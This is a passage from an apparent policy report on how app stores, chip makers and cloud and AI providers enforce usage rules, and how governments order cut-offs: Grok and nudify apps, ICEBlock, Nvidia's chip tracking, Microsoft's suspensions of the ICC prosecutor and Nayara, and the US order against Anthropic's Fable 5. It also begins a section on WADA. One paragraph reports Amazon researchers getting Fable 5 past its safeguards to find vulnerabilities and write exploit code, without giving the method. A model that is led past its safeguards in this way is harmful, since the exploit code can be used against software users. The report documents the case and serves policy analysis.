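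Keeping Grok in the App Store while xAI fixed it is harder to justify. Apple had already concluded that the app broke its rules, the victims included children, and Grok was probably producing far more images than most of the small apps. A temporary removal would have protected people without ending xAI's business on the iPhone. Apple has not publicly explained why it didn't remove the app.

The difficulty of detecting the small apps probably explains the weak enforcement better than the stores' share of app revenue, which the Tech Transparency Project suggests as a possible reason. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found 420 face-swapping apps in the two stores and tested 155. About 70% let a user put someone's face on a nude body with no technical safeguard, and none advertised itself as a nudify app. The April report put the small apps' lifetime revenue at $122 million. At a commission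 of 30%, the two stores would have earned about $37 million, a trivial amount for either company.

Money could be a stronger motive in Grok's case. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, cites a later Tech Transparency Project figure of $3.9 billion in revenue from nudify apps. Sherman is campaign director at UltraViolet, a women's rights group that has called for the apps' removal, and she counts Grok as a nudify app. The total is over 30 times the April figure, probably because it includes revenue from general-purpose apps that people mostly used for other things.

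Both stores have since tightened their procedures. In October Apple amended rule 1.2 to state explicitly that apps must prevent and remove intimate imagery made without consent, including AI-generated imagery. A new rule, 2.5.19, covers apps that show reviewers an innocent version and switch on a harmful feature after approval. Apple's developer news page, *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, describes both changes as clarifications of existing policy. Apple also says that last year it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Those totals cover every kind of abuse, so they show little about nudify apps. Google says it has suspended hundreds of apps with nudify features and restricted searches for "nudify".

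The problem and the political pressure have continued despite the new rules. Sherman cites a Wired investigation that found a network of more than 400 apps people could use to make sexual deepfakes. In November, US senators warned Apple and other companies that Congress would act if they did not, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026).

### ICEBlock

The removal of ICEBlock, which is not an AI app, shows how a government can use the same store to shut out a developer. People used the app to report immigration enforcement in their neighbourhoods, including the location of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents, and it had more than a million users. In June 2025 senior federal officials began threatening to investigate and prosecute its developer, Joshua Aaron, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that now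 represents him. On 2 October Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had that day demanded that Apple remove the app, and Apple complied. Trump administration officials said that the app endangered agents' lives.

Apple removed similar apps the same month, including Red Dot and Eyes Up, which collected videos of ICE activity. According to AppleInsider, Apple told the developers that law enforcement had given it information about violations of rule 1.1.1, on "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". The rule lists religion, race, gender and similar traits, then adds "other targeted groups", and it is stricter on apps likely to harm a targeted person. Apple would have to strain the rule's wording to count federal agents as such a group, and it had already approved the apps under its own guidelines. Its rule on drink-driving checkpoints, which lets apps show only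 those the police have published, is closer in purpose but does not mention immigration.

Apple therefore acted within a day on a rule that barely fitted ICEBlock, but negotiated with xAI over rules that Apple itself said Grok had broken. The senators drew this contrast in January, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office. Such selective enforcement is one sign of capture. One explanation for the difference is that Aaron could do far less damage to Apple than Musk could. Who was asking probably mattered more, because an attorney general can open investigations, while three senators from the minority party can do little except write letters.

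Officials pressed Apple in both cases, so the pressure alone does not make the ICEBlock removal improper. American law distinguishes persuasion from coercion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the same year, it held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi* (Calvert, 2026) places Aaron's case in this line of cases.

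Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in Washington in December 2025, but did not sue Apple. He asked the court to declare that Bondi had unlawfully coerced the company and to forbid further threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App* (2025). According to the suit, the removal of ICEBlock was apparently the first time Apple had removed an American app at the US government's demand. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Apple did not answer a request for comment.

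The government asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that no official had said anything that could reasonably be taken as a threat. Aaron replied in April 2026 that Bondi herself had presented the removal as compliance with her demand, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. Her statement is unusually direct evidence that the demand caused the removal, and the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked such evidence.

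In a parallel case in Illinois, the maker of Eyes Up and the organiser of a Facebook group about ICE sightings won a preliminary injunction the same month. Judge Jorge Alonso found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that the government had coerced Apple and Facebook into suppressing protected speech, according to 9to5Mac. The injunction stops officials from continuing the pressure but does not require either company to restore what it removed, a decision The Indiana Lawyer reported would be up to Apple and Facebook.

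## Chips: what a hardware seller can enforce after the sale

A chip maker has to use most of its power before the sale. A customer who wants the best AI chips has few places to buy them, so Nvidia, the market leader, can refuse the order or attach conditions. Once installed, the chips run without Nvidia's permission. The company still controls software updates, repairs, licences and future orders, but withholding these takes months or years to hurt the customer, whereas an app store can cut a developer off from new users within a day.

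### Refusing or rationing orders

In 2026 Nvidia used its power over orders mainly against neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. From the summer, it told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business on new contracts had to come from customers outside China, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026). The Financial Times heard this from five people. Sales staff apparently gave the instruction only by word of mouth, and Nvidia has not confirmed it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026).

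Nvidia reportedly cut its list of authorised buyers in Asia by more than half, and sent inspectors to customers and phoned them to check that their businesses were genuine (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). In late November, some sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds that they would not supply them if any of the capacity was for Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) links that condition to an American rule that had taken effect a week earlier.

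To apply conditions like these, a seller has to find out who owns the buyer and who rents from it, but it learns little about how the chips are used. The 51% condition counts a Chinese hospital group training a model to read X-rays against the limit, but not a European company running mass surveillance.

A refusal also works only if the customer can't get the chips elsewhere. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone up for resale since the American rule took effect. Smugglers are another source. US prosecutors have charged senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China.

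### Licences, updates and support

Chips need their maker's software, so the maker can write a usage standard into the licence. Nvidia has done this for commercial purposes. A computer needs a program called a driver to use Nvidia's gaming cards, and since 2017 the licence for that program has forbidden most use in data centres. Nvidia said the cards were not designed for that work, but the rule also steered businesses towards its more expensive chips.

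A similar clause could forbid mass surveillance. A customer who broke it would lose the right to use the software, and Nvidia could sue or refuse further updates. But the installed copy would normally keep working, and a lawsuit is a weak threat against a foreign intelligence agency. Nvidia would also have to learn of the breach first, and it can't tell from a licence alone what a customer is running.

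Withdrawing support would hurt more over time. The customer would miss security fixes, might struggle to run new models that need newer software, and would have to find its own replacements for failed parts. This could matter a lot to a company with 50,000 chips but less to an agency with a few hundred, which could buy spares.

Software can sometimes restrict a particular use directly. In 2021 Nvidia designed drivers that recognised the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran them at roughly half speed on gaming cards, because miners were buying up cards meant for gamers. Within weeks the company accidentally released a test driver without the limit, and by 2022 miners could get around the limit on most cards. Mining was also unusually easy to target because every miner ran the same algorithm. Matching faces at a passport gate involves much the same calculations as picking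 protesters out of a crowd, so it would be hard to design a driver that slowed only the second.

Nvidia has additional leverage over neoclouds. Partners must join its chip-monitoring system to keep their official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) explains that Nvidia also guarantees some neoclouds a minimum revenue from their chips in return for a share of anything they earn above that level, and that these neoclouds remain free to rent to other customers. Nvidia could still make future guarantees depend on a usage standard, and a neocloud with large debts would find a guarantee hard to give up.

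### Checking where a chip is

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

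greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from another machine.

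Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in mainland China, but not always a chip in Singapore from one in the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip, since a company in Beijing can rent one that stays in Malaysia.

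When Nvidia presented its location software in December 2025, data centre operators could choose whether to install it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, this was a weakness against smugglers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for neoclouds outside the United States, and that it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. It gave no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not disclosed any penalties.

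The software does collect some information about use. According to Nvidia's technical description, a small program on the customer's machines records how busy the chips are, how much power they draw, how hot they run and whether anyone has tampered with them. Like cloud providers' records, this data does not show what a model is used for.

Customers may accept the software if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a Malaysian office, said his company would install it if that helped customers win approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia's leverage depends on customers wanting to buy more chips. A buyer that doesn't plan to order again can delete the program, and Nvidia would learn only that some chips had stopped reporting.

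### Switching a chip off remotely

A maker could keep much more power by building chips that it can disable. It could send a shut-off command over the internet, but an owner could block this by disconnecting the machines. Or the chip could need a new cryptographic permit every few months and slow down or stop when the old one ran out. Disconnecting the machines would not help the owner then, because the maker would enforce its rule by withholding the next permit.

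Such permits would let Nvidia restrict an installed chip almost as a cloud provider can restrict an account. Nvidia would still need another way to learn what the customer was doing, because the permits don't show how a chip is used.

Nvidia rejected built-in kill switches in August 2025. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such a switch gives attackers a single point from which to disable every chip that has one. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The same family of processors runs hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, so a stolen key could do enormous damage. Reber also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that had built-in government access and that researchers found to be seriously flawed.

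Nvidia had an immediate commercial reason to publish this, in Chinese as well as English. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that the United States had just lifted restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and that China's Cyberspace Administration had summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor. The regulator was also concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Even an unproven suspicion could help Huawei, because a government is unlikely to build essential systems on chips that a foreign company might switch off.

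The security argument against putting a switch in every chip is persuasive. It is weaker against a disclosed permit system confined to the largest data centres, because hospital scanners would not be at risk, although a stolen key could still halt many AI services at once. It applies much less to location checks, because a chip can prove where it is without having a way to be shut down. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that Nvidia said its location software had no kill switch, so the company seems to accept this distinction.

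Reber's post defended optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence no longer fits that description for foreign neoclouds, which will have to run it to keep buying chips.

An American chip maker that could remotely shut off chips it had sold might also alarm the U.S. government. The D.C. Circuit let the Department of War treat Anthropic's ability to restrict Claude as a supply chain risk, and remote control over the department's chips would give a supplier much more power.

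### The Chip Security Act and the remote access rule

Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House. The Senate bill would require built-in location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It would also make the Commerce Department study further measures, including "workload verification", which checks what a chip is running and is the closest the bill comes to enforcing a rule about use. If the department found such measures appropriate, it could require them within another two years.

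The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and it accepts some of their existing security practices, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress still has to pass the bill, as it has done every year for half a century. The final text was not yet public on 4 December, so it is unclear whether the study of workload verification is still included.

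Supporters of location tracking argue that the Commerce Department has too few staff to follow chips through shell companies in several countries. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, points out that data centre chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location should need little new technology. It accuses trade associations of opposing deployment and then citing the lack of it as evidence that tracking won't work. The Fund also expects tracking to allow more exports, because officials could approve sales they would otherwise refuse for fear of smuggling.

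The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that any required tracking function gives hackers something new to attack. An industry group that includes Nvidia also objected, calling tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia considerably weakened that objection when it required foreign neoclouds to use its own tracking software. The security objection still has some force, since a voluntary tool that honest customers install is easier to secure than a required one that smugglers want to break.

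The Commerce Department's remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November, also extends the department's control over installed chips. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

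A data centre that bought its chips lawfully can need a new authorisation if it later rents them to certain companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sellers must warn buyers of this and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Whether the rule applies depends mostly on the customer's nationality, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A data centre that relies on the exemption will presumably have to find out what its customer is running.

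### Refusals over what a customer does with AI

None of Nvidia's reported refusals in 2026 concerned what a customer did with AI, and it is not established that any chip maker has ever refused a customer for that reason without a law requiring it. The 51% condition comes closest, because Nvidia imposed it before the remote access rule existed. Until then, the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia therefore seems to have required more than the law clearly did. But it was acting under pressure from Washington, and the condition concerned who rented the chips rather than how they used them.

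A chip maker has little to gain from going further. It often sells to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company, which rents to the company whose AI causes harm, so the chip maker can't easily discover misuse. By the time a journalist discovers it, the chips have usually been running for months, and refusing the next order would punish the cloud company and all its other customers. The chip maker would also lose the sale, perhaps to a rival with no such rule. Nvidia said in November that it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to countries of concern, and a company that wants governments to make those decisions is unlikely to volunteer to make harder ones about surveillance or weapons.

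If Nvidia wanted to enforce a usage standard, it would probably have to work through cloud providers, as it did with Chinese renters. It could refuse new chips to any provider that did not ban mass surveillance and act on violations. The providers would then have to find the violations, and Microsoft did not find Unit 8200's recordings on its own servers until reporters described them.

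## Cut-offs ordered by a provider's own government

Nvidia chose to limit its Chinese customers, though pressure from the US government probably shaped the limit. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, a government made the rule and the company had to work out what it required. The provider was Microsoft in two of these cases and Anthropic in the third. One of the Microsoft cases involved a rule from the European Union, which is not Microsoft's home government but can punish the company because it does so much business there.

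### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Americans who provide services to a person under these sanctions risk 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info.

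In May, ICC staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Quell (2025) also reported in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that Khan's British bank accounts were blocked.

Microsoft has never clearly explained who switched the account off. Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection", and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, repeated this denial in June but would not describe what had happened, and that the court declined to comment.

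In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, was more definite, telling British MPs that the decision was the ICC's, "not Microsoft's" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When an MP objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction, Milward replied "We did" and added that the court switches its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises a report in The Register.

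Both versions could be partly true. Microsoft may have told the court that it could no longer serve Khan, and the court may then have closed the account itself. In either case, the American government's decision led to the cut-off. Khan probably had some warning, since the talks began in February, and the loss seems to have been permanent.

Khan had little recourse. American staff and consultants at the court filed three lawsuits arguing that the sanctions violated their freedom of expression, but these would not have restored his email. One plaintiff, a prosecutor working on Sudan, won temporary protection from prosecution. Any other American at the court who wanted the same protection would have had to sue separately.

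Microsoft then changed its approach. Its lawyers reportedly concluded that the company only provides a technical platform, so the customer must decide whether an employee under sanctions keeps access. When Trump imposed sanctions on four ICC judges in June 2025, Microsoft left their email accounts running, according to aggregoctt's *European leaders worry they’re too reliant on U.S. tech*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. If the lawyers' reading of the law is right, Khan probably did not have to lose his account. Lawyers call this overcompliance, meaning that a company facing severe penalties and vague wording does more than the rule requires. The new position is somewhat inconsistent with Microsoft's decision three months later to disable services for a single unit inside Israel's defence ministry.

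By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned 11 people at the International Criminal Court (ICC). On 9 October 2026 it extended the sanctions to the whole institution, saying it wanted to cripple the court's "ability to operate". If the ICC does not meet American demands within 180 days, American companies and banks will have to stop dealing with it or face civil and criminal penalties, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. Licences allow much ordinary business, including email, web hosting and video calls, to continue until April 2027.

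According to Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC*, a defence lawyer at the court told the Russian state news agency TASS that Microsoft had stopped cooperating with the court before these sanctions. This claim is unconfirmed.

### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy, an Indian company, owns about 8% of India's oil refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The EU included Nayara in its sanctions over the war in Ukraine on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025).

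Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company could not reach its own data or tools, even though it had fully paid for its licences. Nayara said that Microsoft had acted without notice or consultation, according to Profit's *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (2025). It also argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension, and turned to the Indian company Rediff for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

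Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the services, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract. The court issued notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored full access at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing. Rediff's news site dates the cut to that Monday (Rediff, 2025), which would mean the outage lasted about two days. But Nayara was already in court by then, so the outage may have begun earlier. If it began after the EU's announcement, it lasted at most 12 days.

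Nayara withdrew its petition because Microsoft had restored the services, according to Thyagarajan in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, though Nayara said the court had disposed of the case in its favour. The judge left Nayara free to return to court if the problem recurred and told Microsoft to address any further concerns. No court decided whether the EU's sanctions required Microsoft to cut off the services, or whether they would excuse it for breaking a contract in India.

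The lawsuit seems to have mattered, because Microsoft restored the services while the EU's sanctions were still in place. However, Microsoft also said it was in discussions with the EU, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, and EU officials may have reassured it. Nayara had an advantage because Microsoft has an Indian subsidiary, which an Indian judge can give orders to.

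The wider sanctions did the refinery more lasting harm than the loss of email. Nayara had to cut output because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

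Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

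Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American users, whom the order did not cover, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A billing address in Chicago doesn't show whether a customer is French or American. Many people also use Claude through their employer's software, which may send Anthropic requests from a whole company's staff and automated tools. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

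The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic did not dispute that the method worked, but argued that the result was not dangerous enough to justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in the company's own tests, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases.

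Anthropic was testing its own product, but dozens of outside security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that writes secure code, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The administration said only that hostile users might bypass the safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had further evidence.

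The order looked suspicious because both the government and Amazon had possible motives for acting against Anthropic. The Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and Hegseth publicly welcomed the company's new trouble. But a different department, Commerce, issued this order and lifted the restrictions within three weeks. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells competing models. Some analysts suspected it of undermining a rival, while others thought its researchers were genuinely alarmed. Some reports say that Amazon told Anthropic before it told the White House.

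Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, so foreign organisations in the same programme had to keep waiting. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide the next day.

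Anthropic got the models back through negotiation. A co-founder met Lutnick, and Amodei stayed in the background, which reportedly helped. The company also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised to let officials test its most capable models before release, to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and to give them computing power for research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to address access by foreigners, the subject of the order.

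Customers took no part in these talks and had nobody to appeal to. They could switch to an older Claude model or to another developer's model. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that requires a transparent and fair process. This order did not give the company or its customers such a process.

### Promises and replacements

European officials were worried before they heard about Khan's email. On 30 April 2025, two weeks before AP's report, Smith promised in Brussels that "we will go to court" if any government ordered Microsoft to suspend operations in its European data centres (Fortune 2025). If Microsoft were losing, it would arrange for the services to continue, according to Chan (2025), *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*. Milward told the British MPs that Microsoft had also written commitments to support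 its customers into contracts, and would defend government customers in American courts.

Microsoft's promise has some value because the company can afford a long lawsuit and has a strong commercial reason to fight. But Smith's wording covers orders to stop operating in Europe, whereas the order against Khan named one man. A lawsuit also keeps a service running only if a judge suspends the order in time, and Anthropic had to switch off its models within hours of receiving a letter. The October sanctions may be the first serious test of the promise, in April 2027, though it is unclear whether the promise covers a single international organisation.

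Governments can also try to counter foreign sanctions with their own laws. Nicolas Guillou, a French ICC judge under American sanctions, lost the use of his Visa card and of services such as Amazon and Airbnb. He has asked the EU to activate its Blocking Statute, according to IO+'s *How a French judge exposes your tech dependency* (2026). The statute forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. It would give a Dutch bank a legal reason to keep serving him, but an American parent company would still face prosecution at home. The Dutch government is taking the more modest step of talking to the court's suppliers to discourage them from doing more than the sanctions require.

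The more ambitious response is the sovereign cloud, a service that no foreign government can order shut down. Germany set up a state-owned company, ZenDiS, in 2022 to reduce its dependence on foreign software. According to TechSpot, ZenDiS develops openDesk, an open-source office suite, is working with French authorities on an alternative to Google Docs, and has announced a European consortium to build sovereign infrastructure. These projects are still small compared with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which control about 70% of Europe's cloud market.

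American companies also sell sovereign clouds, which keep European customers' data in Europe under European managers. This may protect customers against some demands, but the parent company must still obey American law. The Gulf states have paid for large data centres on their own territory. After the Fable order, Rayad Kamal Ayub, a consultant in Dubai, similarly argued in *Anthropic's shock suspension of new AI tools is a wake-up call* (2026) that hosting a technology is not the same as controlling it.

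The ICC is the clearest example of a customer that began to leave its provider. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk. In May 2026 it sought suppliers to support open-source operating systems and databases, according to its *EOI 134930 SUSE, Ubuntu and Postgres Support Licences* (2026). But much of the court's work relied on American technology. Prosecutors manage evidence with software from a Chicago company, under a five-year contract signed in 2022, and store it in a system from a Boston company. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar who studies the court's technology, told Justice Info that the court was still working with Microsoft and that it was unclear how far the move had progressed.

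In August 2026 the court also sought access to frontier AI models through a single gateway, according to the ICC's *EOI 135082 AI model access of frontier models via an AI Gateway* (2026). A gateway makes it easier to change models if one supplier withdraws, but it would help less against an order that covered every American developer.

The US government may already be holding back for fear that American providers will lose customers. Peter Harrell, a sanctions specialist at Georgetown University, thinks the United States exempted email and hosting from the October sanctions partly to avoid strengthening the European campaign for digital independence. If he is right, the threat to leave gave European customers some protection well before they had other providers to switch to.

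### How a government can use a provider's power

To enforce its own usage standard, a provider must know who its customers are and be able to shut their accounts quickly. A government with authority over the provider can order it to shut other customers' accounts in the same way. The technical steps are the same whether the customer is a spy agency storing intercepted calls or a prosecutor investigating a president's ally. Contracts usually allow cut-offs ordered by a government, as Google's published terms do.

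The government also has more power than the provider if the two disagree. A provider can overlook a breach of its own policy, but its managers may go to prison if they ignore a sanctions order, and a promise to the customer would be a weak defence. Israel's Nimbus contract reportedly protects it against cut-offs under Google's and Amazon's own policies, but probably not against an American export order.

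Officials can sometimes get a company to restrict or withdraw a product without issuing an order. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved customers after the administration asked it to, and Apple removed ICEBlock the same day officials demanded it. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, officials had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily before they issued the order on it. When Amodei resisted, the government used its legal powers.

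Better enforcement tools can make such orders easier to give. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also took the models away from American companies, some of which had used them to defend their networks. That harm at home may have helped to end the order quickly. If AI developers learn to verify users' nationality, a later government could cut off only foreigners, and few American voters or companies would have a reason to object.

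Khan's account is exposed because Microsoft runs the servers and is subject to American law, not because Microsoft sets usage standards. The account would be no safer if Microsoft abolished its acceptable use policy. Governments have long given similar orders to banks, and some of those orders serve purposes that most people in the affected countries support.

Customers gain real protection from cut-offs only by running the technology themselves, using software or open-weight models that nobody can recall. Microsoft sells a partial version, Azure Local, which can run certain work disconnected from the company for a time. But this independence also prevents a provider from enforcing a ban on mass surveillance. If Unit 8200 had kept its recordings on such a system, Microsoft could have switched off far less of its surveillance work.

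## Anti-doping: how Russia was excluded under a written code

Unit 8200, Karim Khan and Nayara Energy all lost services before anyone outside the dispute had ruled on whether they should. In international sport, a national body that faces exclusion over doping can have a court rule on the exclusion before it takes effect. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has run such a procedure since 2018. The biggest case under this procedure concerned Russia, where officials had covered up athletes' doping and then tampered with the evidence.

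### Who belongs to WADA and who pays for it

After a drug scandal at the 1998 Tour de France, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) called a world conference on doping, which led to the founding of WADA in 1999. Pavot (2025), in a lecture for the United Nations, describes WADA as an unusual hybrid, a private Swiss foundation that governments and sports bodies jointly finance and manage. Governments and sport have equal representation on its board, which WADA decided to enlarge from 38 to 42 members to include more athletes and national anti-doping agencies, according to Sport Resolutions' *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations*. A smaller Executive Committee makes most decisions.

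Governments pay annual dues to WADA, and the Olympic Movement matches them. For 2026 WADA billed the United States almost $4 million and Benin $1,365, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). *US Tensions With WADA Continue Against An Olympic Backdrop* (Weingarten, 2026) puts the American share at about 6% of the budget, more than any other country's.

The World Anti-Doping Code sets out WADA's rules and binds the organisations that sign it, like a contract: the IOC, international sports federations, national Olympic committees and national anti-doping agencies such as Russia's, RUSADA. A signatory that breaks the Code can lose its place in events that the others organise.

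Governments do not sign the Code, because states don't normally bind themselves by contract to a private foundation. Instead, they have joined a UNESCO treaty promising to support the fight against doping, but UNESCO has few means of punishing a state that breaks the promise. WADA can therefore act against a government only through the Code's signatories, for example by requiring the IOC to refuse a Russian minister a pass to the Olympics.

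### From a finding to a penalty

The procedure comes from a document called the International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories, which took effect on 1 April 2018. Before that date, WADA (2021) acknowledged in a legal note, it had no proper legal basis for a case like the one it brought against Russia. The procedure has five steps:

1. WADA looks for breaches through questionnaires, demands for information and audits, which WADA's *2018 ISCCS* (2018) lists among its methods.
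2. WADA tells the signatory what to correct, and the signatory draws up a plan. If it fails to follow the plan, it gets a final opportunity. Urgent cases go through a faster procedure.
3. An independent Compliance Review Committee recommends a penalty and conditions for return. If WADA's Executive Committee wants something different, it has to send the case back for a second recommendation.
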